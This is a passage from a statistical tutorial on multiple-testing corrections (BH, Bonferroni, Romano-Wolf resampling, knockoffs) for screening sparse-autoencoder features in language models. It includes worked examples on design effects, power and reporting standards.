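In other words, a higher p-value for a null feature must never make high p-values elsewhere less likely.

For one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, PRDS holds if no true null's statistic is negatively correlated with any other test's statistic. SAE features can easily violate this condition. When an SAE allows only a fixed number of features to be active on each token, as Kerrigan and colleagues' does, one feature's activation can keep another from being active. Features for different topics also tend to be active in different documents, which makes their averages negatively correlated.

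Most screens use two-sided tests, which can violate PRDS even when every correlation is positive, because a statistic far below zero has the same small p-value as one far above. Statisticians long conjectured that BH still controls the FDR for two-sided normal tests with any correlations. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) disproves this conjecture for every level q between 0 and 1. At q = 0.05, Lei constructed examples whose FDR comes arbitrarily close to 0.063 for two-sided tests and 0.081 for one-sided tests. The true worst case could be higher, but the correlations in these examples were chosen to inflate the FDR.

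The effect of negative dependence on the FDR does not appear to get worse as an SAE grows. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) proves that when the true nulls are weakly negatively dependent, the FDR has an upper limit that does not depend on the number of tests. This limit is often much higher than the actual rate. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026) gives another such limit for normally distributed test statistics whose correlations decay, even slowly. Nobody seems to have checked whether SAE features meet either condition.

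The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure controls the FDR under any dependence. It runs BH with q divided by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{i} \approx \ln m + 0.577$$

which is about 10.97 for 32,768 tests, so q = 0.05 becomes 0.0046. Without further assumptions this roughly elevenfold penalty cannot be smaller, because there are artificial examples where BH's FDR reaches the limit. The penalty also makes Benjamini-Yekutieli pointless for short lists. If it rejects ten or fewer hypotheses, Bonferroni rejects all of them too and controls the stricter FWER.

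The following cutoffs are for 32,768 features at a level of 0.05. Those for Holm, BH and Benjamini-Yekutieli are for the case where the method rejects 500 hypotheses.

| Method | Error rate | Valid under any dependence | Cutoff in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Each test separately | Yes | 1.96 |
| BH | FDR | No | 3.37 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | FDR | Yes | 3.98 |
| Bonferroni with cutoff 5α/m | k-FWER, k = 5 | Yes | 4.48 |
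| Holm | FWER | Yes | 4.80 |
| Bonferroni | FWER | Yes | 4.81 |

BH is a reasonable choice for a catalogue, provided the p-values are valid. Knockoffs and a variant of BH based on e-values do not need the PRDS condition. A more practical concern is that correlation makes the share of false rejections vary more between samples. If an SAE contains 200 near-copies of one null feature, BH will reject almost all of them or almost none. Most lists will then have a smaller share of false features than the average, but a few will contain about 200 of them.

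### Resampling all features together

Bonferroni allows for the worst possible dependence, which is wasteful if features are strongly correlated. In the extreme case where all 32,768 features are copies of one another, the screen is really a single test and 1.96 standard errors would be enough. Romano and Wolf (2007), in *Control of generalized error rates in multiple testing*, developed a method that estimates the right cutoff from the data. For the ordinary FWER, it works as follows:

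1. Compute a t-statistic for every feature.
2. Resample whole documents, using the same draw for all features, and recompute every t-statistic after subtracting the original estimates, so that no feature has an effect in the resampled data.
3. Record the largest absolute t-statistic in that draw.
4. Repeat thousands of times, take the 95th percentile of these maxima as the cutoff, and reject every feature above it.
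5. Remove the rejected features, compute a new cutoff from the rest, and continue until there are no more rejections.

Because each resample uses the same documents for every feature, the maxima reflect the correlations between features. To control the k-FWER, the analyst records the k-th largest statistic instead of the largest. Up to k − 1 of the earlier rejections may be false, so each later step puts k − 1 of the rejected features back before computing the new cutoff, choosing the k − 1 that make the cutoff highest.

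About 10,000 draws are enough to estimate the 95th percentile of the maxima well. Permutation tests on single features need far more shuffles to reach the Bonferroni threshold.

### Carlson's framework

*Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) bases a complete method for screening texts on this idea. The method is for economists who have a few hundred survey answers and want to find out how the answers differ without choosing the themes in advance.

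The first step is to run each text through a language model and an SAE, and record a 1 for every feature that is active on at least one token and a 0 for the rest. This leaves one row per text, so correlated tokens are no longer a problem, but it discards how strongly and how often each feature is active. Longer texts also have more chances to activate any feature, so a treatment that makes people write more could appear to affect many features.

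In an experiment where a share π of participants received the treatment, the effect on feature j is

$$\theta_j = \mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{D_i - \pi}{\pi(1-\pi)}\,Y_{ij}\right]$$

where Dᵢ is 1 for treated participants and Yᵢⱼ is 1 if the feature is active in text i. This equals the difference between the two groups in the probability that the feature is active.

Carlson then applies Romano and Wolf's method with a different kind of resampling. Each draw multiplies every text's deviation from the average by a random normal number ξᵢ:

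$$S^*_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\,\frac{X_{ij}-\bar X_j}{\hat\sigma_j}$$

Here Xᵢⱼ is text i's contribution to the estimate for feature j, and σ̂ⱼ is the standard deviation of those contributions. All features share the same ξᵢ, which preserves the correlations between them.

Finally, a language model writes a description of each significant feature from the ten texts where it is most active. Another model then uses the description to predict whether the feature is active in texts that Carlson set aside, usually 15 per cent of the sample. Carlson calls a feature well interpreted if these predictions are more than 75 per cent accurate. This is a weak standard for rare features, because if a feature is active in 10 per cent of texts, a model that always predicts "inactive" is 90 per cent accurate.

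A 2026 revision of the paper reanalyses data from four published economics papers, one of which supplies two experiments:

| Data | Texts | Features | Discoveries, FWER | Discoveries, k-FWER with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of inflation after reading an expert account | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Explanations of inflation after reading a news article | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Perceived reasons for opposing police defunding | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
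| Work emails written with or without ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |
| Survey answers about the causes of inflation | 428 | 1,173 | Not given | 186 |

In the first experiment, some participants read an account in which an expert blamed inflation on pent-up demand. The original researchers had coded the answers by hand and found that this theme became 37.8 percentage points more common. In the screen, a feature for words such as "consumer" and "demand" increased by nearly as much. The hand coding had also shown a 7.9-point drop in mentions of an energy crisis. No energy feature fell in the screen, but several features about the war in Ukraine did.

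In the police-defunding experiment, participants saw a tweet indicating that someone had joined a campaign against defunding either before or after reading an article that supported the campaign, and they explained why the person had joined. All five discoveries under FWER control concerned articles or their sources, a pattern the original researchers had already noticed. With k = 5, the screen also detected a rise of nearly 10 points in mentions of academic credentials. The researchers had run a separate experiment to examine that explanation.

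These results suggest that accounting for correlation adds little for this SAE. Bonferroni found 97 features in the first experiment and the resampling method found 106, while both found three in the second. Allowing up to four false discoveries (k = 5) made a much larger difference. The researcher can then be confident that at least 13 of the 17 discoveries in the news experiment are real, but can't tell which ones. The researcher has to choose k in advance, because switching from 1 to 5 after a disappointing result invalidates the error rate.

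There are fewer distinct findings than discoveries, because several features can respond to the same phrase. In the email data, three features responded to "I hope this email finds you well".

The 186 discoveries in the last row are unsurprising, because the null hypothesis was that a feature's probability of being active is zero, and a single active text disproves that. Carlson had already dropped features that were never active, so all 1,173 nulls were false before the test began. The useful results are the confidence intervals for how common each theme is, which Carlson also regards as the main point of that analysis.

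The method's guarantee holds only in large samples. It allows the number of features to grow almost exponentially with the number of texts n, but the proof needs

$$\frac{k^8\,\log^5(pn)}{n}$$

to approach zero, where p is the number of features. For the 138 emails, this is about 3,300 even with k = 1. That does not mean the method fails there, but the theorem offers no reassurance for a sample of this size. Carlson ran placebo tests on the police-defunding data, and error control seemed reliable until k passed 1,700. The email data need a similar check more urgently.

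### What belongs in the family

All these methods control an error rate over a family of tests, and the analyst decides what the family includes. The family should include every test that could have produced the reported claim. Moghadasi and Ghaderi examined layer 8 partly because its features were well documented, so 24,576 is a fair count of the tests in their family. If they had searched all twelve layers and reported the best feature, the family would have had 294,912 tests.

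With Bonferroni, counting every test performed raises the cutoff only slightly. Going from one layer to twelve, for example, raises it from 4.75 to 5.23 standard errors. The same applies to trying several SAEs, ways of pooling tokens or definitions of the label.

BH needs more care because adding tests can loosen its rejection threshold. Suppose 3,000 features of an SAE respond to French text and none responds to deception. An analyst who screens all 32,768 features for both labels and runs BH once on the combined p-values will reject about 3,150 hypotheses. Fewer than 5 per cent of these rejections will be false, as intended, but they will include about 79 features wrongly identified as responding to deception. Running BH separately for each label prevents this.

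Separate runs can also mislead readers if researchers report only the labels that yielded discoveries. If 20 independent labels are unrelated to every feature, the chance that at least one yields a discovery is about 64 per cent. A claim that the model represents some label on the list therefore also needs a correction across labels.

Few papers examine how much the choice of family affects the results. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026), a study of models trained on cell biology data, applied BH to families of 95, 153 and 27 tests. Twelve of its 17 main conclusions were the same under all three choices.

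Changing the SAE can matter even more. Carlson's first version used a different SAE for the inflation survey and reported 818 discoveries, compared with 186 in the revision. For police defunding, the number of discoveries rose from 2 in the first version to 5 in the revision under FWER control, and from 11 to 15 with k = 5. The revision also set aside part of each sample, so the SAE was not the only change. But if a researcher tried both SAEs and reported the better result, the error control would not account for that choice.

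Some screens add effect-size thresholds to the significance test. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 others. To qualify, a feature needed a Bonferroni-corrected p-value of at most 0.01 from a rank test, an AUC of at least 0.6 and a standardised difference of at least 0.3. The study then kept the top 100. With 1,000 texts in each group, an AUC of 0.6 is at least 7.7 standard errors from chance on the same rank test, so any feature that met the AUC threshold also met the p-value threshold.

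Dropping small effects from a Bonferroni or Holm list preserves error control, because a shorter list cannot contain more false features. Dropping them from a list chosen to control the false discovery rate (FDR) can break that control if it removes a larger fraction of the real features than of the false ones.

### Filtering features before testing

Testing 512 features instead of 32,768 lowers the Bonferroni cutoff from 4.81 to 3.90 standard errors, but only some ways of choosing the 512 are valid.

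A filter is safe if it does not use the labels, for example if it keeps features that are active in at least ten documents overall. Under the null hypothesis, the labels are unrelated to the activations, so this filter does not favour features with small p-values. Enkhbayar's filter, average absolute activation over all sentences, was safe for this reason. The paper suggests that this score favours features that are "both active and discriminative", but a score computed without the labels cannot identify which features discriminate between them. The filter may also discard rare features that matter. Carlson's filter for the inflation survey was safe too. It removed the half of the features that were most active in the SAE's training data, because these often respond to grammar.

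Filtering features by their association with the label is invalid if the test uses the same texts. Suppose none of the 32,768 features is related to the label and the analyst keeps the 512 with the largest difference between classes. Their p-values will all be below about 0.016. BH on those 512 tests will reject all of them, because its threshold at rank 512 is 0.05. Bonferroni will reject about three.

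To check a filter, the analyst can shuffle the labels and rerun the filter. A safe filter keeps the same features. Requiring a feature to be active in at least ten documents passes this check, but requiring ten positive documents does not, because that count depends on the labels. The analyst also has to choose the filter's cutoff before seeing how many discoveries each setting gives.

Selecting features by label is fine when the aim is only to generate hypotheses. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) keeps the 16 to 256 features that best separate two classes of text, then ranks them with a regression. Any p-value for those features would have to come from texts that were not used to select them.

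### Splitting the sample

Sample splitting lets an analyst use the labels to select features without invalidating the later tests. The analyst randomly divides the documents into two parts, searches for features in one part by any method, and tests the chosen features on the other, correcting only for the number chosen. All documents from one cluster must stay in the same part, as in grouped cross-validation.

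Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to choose features, running the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure separately for each task, and held out 1,755 to measure the effects of interventions. They also identify which analyses they planned only after seeing the aggregate results, which matters because a held-out sample becomes less useful each time a researcher looks at it and designs another analysis.

Splitting the data reduces power. If only one feature in an SAE has a real effect, and its expected estimate is 6 standard errors from zero in the full sample, Bonferroni on the full sample detects it about 88 per cent of the time. With two equal halves, the expected estimate is 4.2 standard errors from zero in each. The feature has to rank among, say, the top 20 in one half and then pass a cutoff of 3.02 in the other, which happens about 70 per cent of the time. For a simple screen, testing everything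 on the full sample is therefore often better. Splitting is more useful when the search is too complicated for the researcher to count the tests, or when the researcher wants an unbiased estimate of the effect.

### Estimates for selected features

Even if every feature on a list has a real effect, the estimates used to select them are usually too large. Suppose a feature's true effect is 3 standard errors and the cutoff is 4.81. The feature passes only if noise raises the estimate by at least 1.81 standard errors. When it does, the estimate averages 5.2 standard errors, or 1.7 times the true effect, and the ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true effect only 29% of the time.

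One solution is to report estimates and intervals computed only from held-out documents, so that they are valid because the selection did not depend on those documents. Another is to use simultaneous intervals, which replace 1.96 with the cutoff from the screen. Bonferroni intervals of plus or minus 4.81 standard errors have at least a 95 per cent chance of covering the true values for all 32,768 features at once, so they remain valid however the researcher chooses which features to show. Carlson's intervals for k = 5 are narrower, but up to four of them may miss the true value.

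The top-ranked feature has the largest expected bias, and its position is also unstable. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's screen, the standardised differences of the top ten features ranged only from 2.66 to 2.93. When they repeated the study with five random seeds for generating the prompts, the feature about keys came first with only one of them. The failure rate on prompts about keys was high with all five, at 75 to 93 per cent.

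## A worked feature screen with both corrections

A feature screen needs one correction for the correlation between tokens and another for the number of tests. The example below uses assumed inputs, not data from a real model. It first corrects only for the number of tests, then makes both corrections to show what changes.

The screen tests all 32,768 features of an SAE for a difference between 100 positive and 100 negative documents of 500 tokens each. Every token has its document's label. Every feature has an intraclass correlation of 0.02, which gives a design effect of 10.98. The correct standard error is therefore 3.31 times the naive one, which treats the 100,000 tokens as independent.

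### Correcting only for the number of tests

Suppose first that no feature has anything to do with the label. The z-value of a null feature (its estimate divided by its standard error) should have a standard deviation of 1. With the naive standard error it has a standard deviation of 3.31, so the share of features beyond a cutoff c is

$$P\left(|Z| > \frac{c}{3.31}\right)$$

where Z is a standard normal variable. At the usual cutoff of 1.96, about 55 per cent of the features pass, or 18,160. The Bonferroni cutoff of 4.81 lets through 14.7 per cent, or about 4,800, although the procedure is supposed to keep the chance of even one false positive to 5 per cent. If the features are roughly independent of one another, BH at 5 per cent rejects about 16,300, half of the SAE, and all of these rejections are false.

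BH fails because it estimates the number of false rejections from the p-values. Its cutoff here is about p = 0.025. If the p-values were correct, about 820 of 32,768 true nulls would fall below that cutoff. BH finds 16,300 p-values below it, and 820 is 5 per cent of that number, so the list appears to meet the target. Bonferroni relies on a similar premise, that a true null has a p-value below 0.0000015 with a probability of at most 0.0000015. The actual probability in this example is 0.147, nearly 100,000 times as large.

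The naive test's relative error is far worse at the strict thresholds that corrections use than at the 0.05 threshold, where it produces 11 times too many false positives. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, point out that, in general, familywise error control depends on the relative accuracy of p-values rather than their absolute accuracy, so an error too small to matter in one test can invalidate a screen.

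Linguists have seen this happen with real text. Bestgen, in *Inadequacy of the chi-squared test to examine vocabulary differences between corpora*, re-examined a comparison of word frequencies in five national varieties of English. The original study had made 509,920 tests, with a Bonferroni correction meant to limit the chance of any false positive to 0.1 per cent. Bestgen shuffled whole texts among the five collections 10,000 times, which removes any real difference between them. About ten of the shuffled datasets should have contained a significant word, but all 10,000 did, with an average of 577 each. Applying the original study's requirement that words be spread across several parts of a collection only reduced the average to 170.

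### A token-level z of 16

An estimate survives both corrections if it is at least 4.81 correct standard errors from zero. In naive standard errors, that is

$$4.81 \times \sqrt{10.98} \approx 15.9$$

A reader can therefore discount a token-level z of 8 in a paper with data like these, even though its p-value is about 10⁻¹⁵. With BH, the required z depends on the number of discoveries. If BH rejects the null for 500 features, the cutoff is 3.37 correct standard errors, or about 11 naive ones.

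In Bestgen's data, the cutoff that achieved the intended error rate was 22.8, compared with about 6 in theory. With the higher cutoff, 31 of more than 1,000 words in the real collections remained significant. "Color" and "center" were no longer significant, even though both are typical of American English.

A single higher cutoff is a poor fix because some words are spread across texts more unevenly than others. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) compared fiction by men and women in the British National Corpus. The name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in the men's fiction, all in one book, and 169 times in the women's. A test that treats words as independent gives p < 0.0001, while Welch's t-test on the name's frequency in each text gives p = 0.44.

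Lijffijt and colleagues also split the fiction texts at random 500 times and checked whether each word's p-values were evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should be when there is no real difference between the groups. Two word-level tests failed this check for 58 and 65 per cent of the 3,302 words. Three tests that used one value per text failed for 4 to 5 per cent, mostly rare words concentrated in a few texts.

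SAE features probably vary in the same way. A feature for legal language would need a cutoff well above 16, and one for commas might need little more than 4.81. A cutoff of 16 is useful for judging a published token-level result when only the average design effect is known, but an analyst with the data should compute each feature's standard error.

### The same screen with documents as the unit

The analyst now averages each feature over the 500 tokens of every document, which reduces 3.3 billion activations to a table of 200 rows and 32,768 columns. A Welch's t-test on each column then compares the 100 positive documents with the 100 negative ones. If no feature differs between the two groups, about 1,638 features pass at 0.05, which is the expected 5 per cent. With a Bonferroni correction, no feature passes in at least 95 per cent of such screens.

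To see how much the correction reduces power, suppose that 300 features differ between the classes, each by 0.1 of the standard deviation of its token activations. The correct standard error of each difference is 0.021 on the same scale, so the expected estimate is 4.77 standard errors from zero. The average results would be as follows.

| Analysis | Real features found, of 300 | False features reported |
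|---|---|---|
| Tokens, no correction | 300 | 18,000 |
| Tokens, BH | 300 | 16,200 |
| Tokens, Bonferroni | 300 | 4,800 |
| Documents, no correction | 299 | 1,620 |
| Documents, BH | 268 | 14 |
| Documents, Bonferroni | 146 | 0.05 |

The token-level analyses find every real feature, but even the strictest of them also selects 16 false features for every real one. BH on document averages misses 32 real features, but about 95 per cent of the features it selects are real. Bonferroni misses half of the real features, so it is worth using only if a single false one would do serious harm. These figures use the normal distribution. With 200 documents, a t-test is slightly stricter, with a Bonferroni cutoff of 4.96 instead of 4.81.

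Biologists have compared the two approaches on data where they knew the answer. Single-cell experiments measure the activity of thousands of genes in many cells from a few animals, so genes correspond to features, cells to tokens and animals to documents. *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* (Squair, Gautier and colleagues, 2021) tested 14 methods on 18 datasets, using bulk measurements of the same purified cell populations as a reference. The six best methods all combined the cells of each animal or other replicate before testing. This advantage disappeared when the researchers combined random groups of cells instead, so it came from grouping cells by replicate, not from averaging alone. Methods that compared individual cells found hundreds of "changed" genes in simulated data with no difference between the groups.

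A mixed model is the main alternative to averaging. In *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, Murphy and Skene (2022) corrected and reran an earlier comparison on single-cell data and found that combining each individual's cells did better than mixed models. This supports averaging, the simpler choice, for a feature screen too, though nobody appears to have run the same comparison on SAE activations.

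### Effect sizes and fresh documents

A difference of 0.1 token standard deviations is two-thirds of a standard deviation between documents, because document averages vary much less than single tokens and have a standard deviation of only 0.148 on the same scale. The difference sounds negligible in token units but not in document units, so a paper that reports a standardised difference has to state which standard deviation it used.

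Each reported feature also needs an interval. For an estimate of 0.12, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.16, and the simultaneous Bonferroni interval runs from 0.02 to 0.22.

Because of selection, the real features that pass Bonferroni have an average estimate of 0.117 instead of the true 0.1. The bias is larger at the top of the list. If the estimates for the 300 features vary independently, the largest will average about 0.16, even though every feature has the same true effect. A paper that describes its best feature and quotes the screening estimate would overstate the effect by about 60 per cent.

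The researchers can solve this by testing on fresh documents. For example, they could choose ten features from the BH list and test only those on another 200 documents. With a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, the cutoff is 2.81, and each real feature has a more than 97 per cent chance of passing. The new estimates are also free of selection bias, provided the researchers report all ten and not just those that passed.

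Fresh documents from the same source will reproduce any confounder in that source. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study of GPT-2's failures, new prompts from the same generator would again have included "the keys", the object behind their top feature. They ran a more informative check by repeating the screen on the 255 prompts without that object, and the number of significant features fell from 146 to 5. Only 19 failures remained, so some of the drop reflects lost statistical power, but most of the original 146 features were probably tracking "the keys".

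If researchers claim that the model uses a feature, they should also ablate it on the fresh documents. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the model's score for the answer. Where the ablation had any effect, predictions from a probe, which rest on association, were right in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases, compared with 91 to 97 per cent for predictions from the model's gradients.

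### The floor under permutation p-values

An analyst who distrusts the t-test for skewed activations may prefer a permutation test, but with few documents that test cannot produce a small enough p-value. Suppose the label varies within documents, such as whether a token is a digit, and the researcher has 20 documents. Sign-flipping the document differences gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns. Even if all 20 differences are large and point the same way, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

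$$\frac{2}{2^{20}} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{-6}$$

With 20 documents, the smallest possible p-value is above the Bonferroni threshold of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for 32,768 features, so no feature can pass, however strong its effect. Adding one document halves that minimum and makes a discovery possible. If labels are fixed by document, a shuffling test needs at least 12 documents in each class for a feature to pass. BH can reject two features with only 20 documents if both have the minimum p-value, because its threshold for the second-ranked p-value is 3.1 × 10⁻⁶.

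With 200 documents, the number of shuffles sets the smallest possible p-value instead. With a thousand shuffles that minimum is 1/1,001, and BH would reject nothing unless at least 655 features reached it.

Some software avoids this floor by leaving the real labelling out of the count, so the p-value can be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth calculate that testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles would give about 30 p-values of zero even if no gene had a real effect. The screen in this example would give about 33. A p-value of zero remains significant after any correction.

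Comparing each feature's statistic with the largest statistic from each shuffle, as Romano and Wolf's method does, avoids the problem. This comparison already accounts for the number of features, so the p-value only has to fall below 0.05. Even 20 documents can then be enough if a feature's statistic is far larger than the shuffled maxima.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used this approach on about 32,000 features of Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct to look for those behind the philosophical vocabulary the model uses when asked what fascinates it. They averaged each feature over the tokens of each answer and compared philosophical answers with answers to practical requests, such as a recipe. The largest difference for any feature was 31.55. In 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and was always far below 31.55, which gives a p-value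 of 1/201, or about 0.005.

However, their shuffles moved individual answers, and the answers came from only 20 prompts of each kind, with 100 answers per prompt. If all the answers to a prompt were identical, shuffling whole prompts would raise the typical maximum almost tenfold, to about 14. The difference of 31.55 would still stand out, but the difference of 11.87 for the feature they ranked first on a different score would not. The true correlation is surely lower than that. Shuffling whole prompts would show which differences stand out, and there are enough prompts to do it, since 20 of each kind allow more than 100 billion arrangements.

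### How many documents to collect

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. To have 80 per cent power, the expected estimate must exceed the cutoff by 0.84 standard errors. For a screen with equal classes, the total number of documents is then

$$G = 4\,(z_{\alpha/2} + 0.84)^2\;\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}\;\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where z_{α/2} is the cutoff, m the number of tokens per document, σ the standard deviation of token activations and δ the difference to detect. Miller gives a formula of the same form for comparing two language models on a set of test questions.

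For a difference of 0.1σ, a researcher who tests one feature named in advance needs about 70 documents. Bonferroni over all 32,768 features needs about 280, because

$$\left(\frac{4.81+0.84}{1.96+0.84}\right)^2 \approx 4.1$$

BH needs about 156 documents if it makes 500 discoveries, and a test of ten chosen features needs about 117. With the example's 200 documents, the smallest difference detectable with 80 per cent power is 0.118σ under Bonferroni and 0.059σ for a single test.

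Testing 32,768 features instead of one requires only four times as many documents, and an SAE with a million features would need only about a quarter more than this one. A researcher planning a study therefore gains more by collecting documents than by looking for a smaller SAE.

### Why longer documents stop helping

The middle fraction in the formula for G can be split in two:

$$\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m} = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}$$

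Only the second part shrinks as documents get longer. In the example, the two parts are 0.02 and 0.00196, so even documents of unlimited length would reduce the number of documents required by only 9 per cent.

The table covers different intraclass correlations and document lengths. The fourth and fifth columns describe the naive analysis, and the last column gives the number of documents a correct Bonferroni analysis needs to detect a difference of 0.1σ with 80 per cent power.

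| ρ | Tokens per document | Design effect | Token-level z needed | False features passing naive Bonferroni | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 100 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 153 |
| 0.002 | 500 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 22 | 51 |
| 0.002 | 2,000 | 5.0 | 10.7 | 1,030 | 32 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 175 | 380 |
| 0.02 | 500 | 11.0 | 15.9 | 4,800 | 280 |
| 0.02 | 2,000 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 14,800 | 262 |
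| 0.1 | 100 | 10.9 | 15.9 | 4,800 | 1,392 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 50.9 | 34.3 | 16,400 | 1,300 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 200.9 | 68.1 | 24,100 | 1,282 |

Increasing document length from 100 to 500 tokens cuts the required number of documents by two-thirds when ρ = 0.002, but by almost nothing when ρ = 0.1. Longer documents are therefore worth using at the lower ρ. The table applies only if ρ does not depend on document length.

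Extra tokens per document also make the naive analysis worse, because they shrink its standard error without adding much information. In simulations by Squair and colleagues, adding cells increased false discoveries, while adding replicates reduced them. Spreading the example's 100,000 tokens over 1,000 documents of 100 tokens would lower the design effect from 11 to 3 and give far more documents than the 380 needed. But if the researcher makes short documents by truncating long ones to their first 100 tokens, the result applies only to the beginnings of documents.

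The same limit applies to sampling repeated answers to each question. In an example from Miller, two models answer 198 questions. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference detectable with 80 per cent power from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Even with unlimited answers per question, the smallest detectable difference would be about 6.6 points by Miller's formula.

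### What a paper should report

A reader can check a screen only if the paper gives the number of independent units as well as the number of rows. Miller recommends printing the number of clusters next to the number of questions, with the standard error in brackets under each estimate. Nadaf tabulates the unit for every measurement, such as 195 rows in 75 prompt clusters for one entry and 670 rows in 52 for another, and marks statistics computed at a different unit from the rest. A full report of the worked screen, with 300 real features, would contain these entries.

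| Item | Entry for this screen |
|---|---|
| Claim | New documents from the same source; this model and this SAE |
| Independent unit | Document: 100 positive, 100 negative (100,000 tokens) |
| Score | Mean activation over all 500 tokens |
| Design effect | 10.98 for every feature; in real data, the median and range |
| Tests performed | 32,768 features, one layer, one label, no filter |
| Test and correction | Welch's t-test on document averages; BH at 5 per cent |
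| Result | 282 features, with a p-value cutoff of about 0.0004 |
| Effect sizes | Differences with 95% intervals, in token and document standard deviations |
| Detectable effect | 0.09 token standard deviations at 80 per cent power |
| Fresh documents | Estimates for all ten features chosen for close study |
| Other analyses | Every other layer, SAE, label or pooling rule tried |

The smallest effect a screen can detect matters most when the screen finds nothing. A finding that no feature tracks deception means little if the study could only have detected differences several times larger than any researchers would expect.

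Researchers should also publish the table of document averages with the labels and document identifiers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi released their full matrix of 300 prompts by 24,576 features, which takes about 28 megabytes. The table for this screen would take about 26 megabytes. With it, a reader could rerun the tests with another correction, or regroup the documents if some turn out to be copies.

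## Knockoffs and e-values as alternatives to p-values

In the worked screen, about 5 per cent of the features that BH selected using document averages were false discoveries. BH's FDR guarantee depends on how the features are correlated, and the p-values are valid only if the researcher fixes the number of documents in advance. Knockoffs control the FDR however the features are correlated. E-values do too, and they let the researcher stop collecting data at any point.

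### The null hypothesis behind knockoffs

The t-test in the worked screen compares one feature's average between two classes and ignores all the other features. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, test whether a feature adds anything about the label for someone who already knows every other feature. If Y is the label, X_j is feature j and X₋ⱼ is all the other features, the null hypothesis is

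$$Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$$

which means that Y is independent of X_j given the rest.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose positive reviews contain more exclamation marks, but only because enthusiastic reviewers use them. A feature for exclamation marks passes the t-test, but it is null for knockoffs if other features already capture the enthusiasm. A feature can also fail the t-test and be non-null for knockoffs. In an example from Candès and colleagues, a label is 1 when exactly one of two coin tosses is heads, so the two tosses together determine the label even though neither predicts it alone.

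If an SAE has two identical features for praise, each is null given the other, so knockoffs may select neither. Near-copies are a practical problem in SAEs. In Carlson's email data, three features responded to the same greeting, and a knockoff analysis could miss all three. Knockoffs are therefore better for finding a small set of features that each add information about the label, and the t-test for listing every feature that tracks it.

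### Building the copies

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that keeps its correlations with other features but carries no extra information about the outcome. Formally, exchanging any set S of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution unchanged:

$$(X,\tilde X)_{\mathrm{swap}(S)} \overset{d}{=} (X,\tilde X)$$

The analyst must also generate the knockoffs without looking at the labels.

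If the features are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the analyst can draw each document's knockoffs from

$$\tilde X \mid X \sim \mathcal N\!\left(X - X\Sigma^{-1}D,\;\; 2D - D\Sigma^{-1}D\right)$$

where D is a diagonal matrix of chosen numbers s_j. Each knockoff then has the same variance as its original and the same covariance with every other feature. Its covariance with its own original is lower by s_j. For a feature with variance 1 and s_j = 0.9, the original and its copy have a correlation of 0.1. A large s_j makes the two easy to tell apart and gives the method more power, but strong correlations between features force s_j towards zero.

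### From W to a list of features

The rest of the method has four steps:

1. Fit one model that predicts the label from all the features and all the knockoffs together. A common choice is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.
2. For each feature, compute W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|, the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's.
3. For any threshold t, let N₊(t) be the number of features with W_j of at least t, and N₋(t) the number with W_j of −t or less. Find the smallest positive t for which

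$$\frac{1+N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q$$

4. Select every feature with W_j of at least t.

Swapping a null feature with its knockoff leaves the distribution of the data unchanged but reverses the sign of W_j, so a null feature is equally likely to have a positive or a negative W_j. The number of features with W_j ≤ −t therefore estimates how many null features have W_j ≥ t. Dividing this estimate by the total number of features with W_j ≥ t estimates the share of false selections.

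The version with the added 1, called knockoff+, controls the FDR at q in samples of any size. But because of the added 1, it can only select either no features or at least 1/q features, which is 10 at q = 0.1 and 20 at q = 0.05.

### Enkhbayar's 129 features

Enkhbayar applied knockoff+ at q = 0.1 to the 512 most active features of the Pythia-70M SAE, using 4,096 labelled items from SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The method selected 129 features with W of at least 0.158. At most 11 features can have had a W of −0.158 or lower, because knockoff+ adds one to that count and 12/129 is just under 0.1.

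Enkhbayar claims error control without assuming normality, but draws the knockoffs from a normal distribution. One of the top features was active on only 5.2 per cent of the items, so its real values are mostly zero. A normal knockoff is almost never exactly zero, so the two are easy to tell apart and the swap condition fails. Candès and colleagues found that the method tolerated some errors in the estimated distribution, but that is little reassurance for data this far from normal. Enkhbayar does not report a direct check, which would be to keep the real activations, generate artificial labels from a few chosen features and count how many other features the method selects.

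Keeping only the 512 most active features is safe because the filter ignores the labels, but it changes the null hypothesis, which now conditions on 511 other features instead of 32,767. A feature may be selected only because it correlates with a rarer one that the filter removed.

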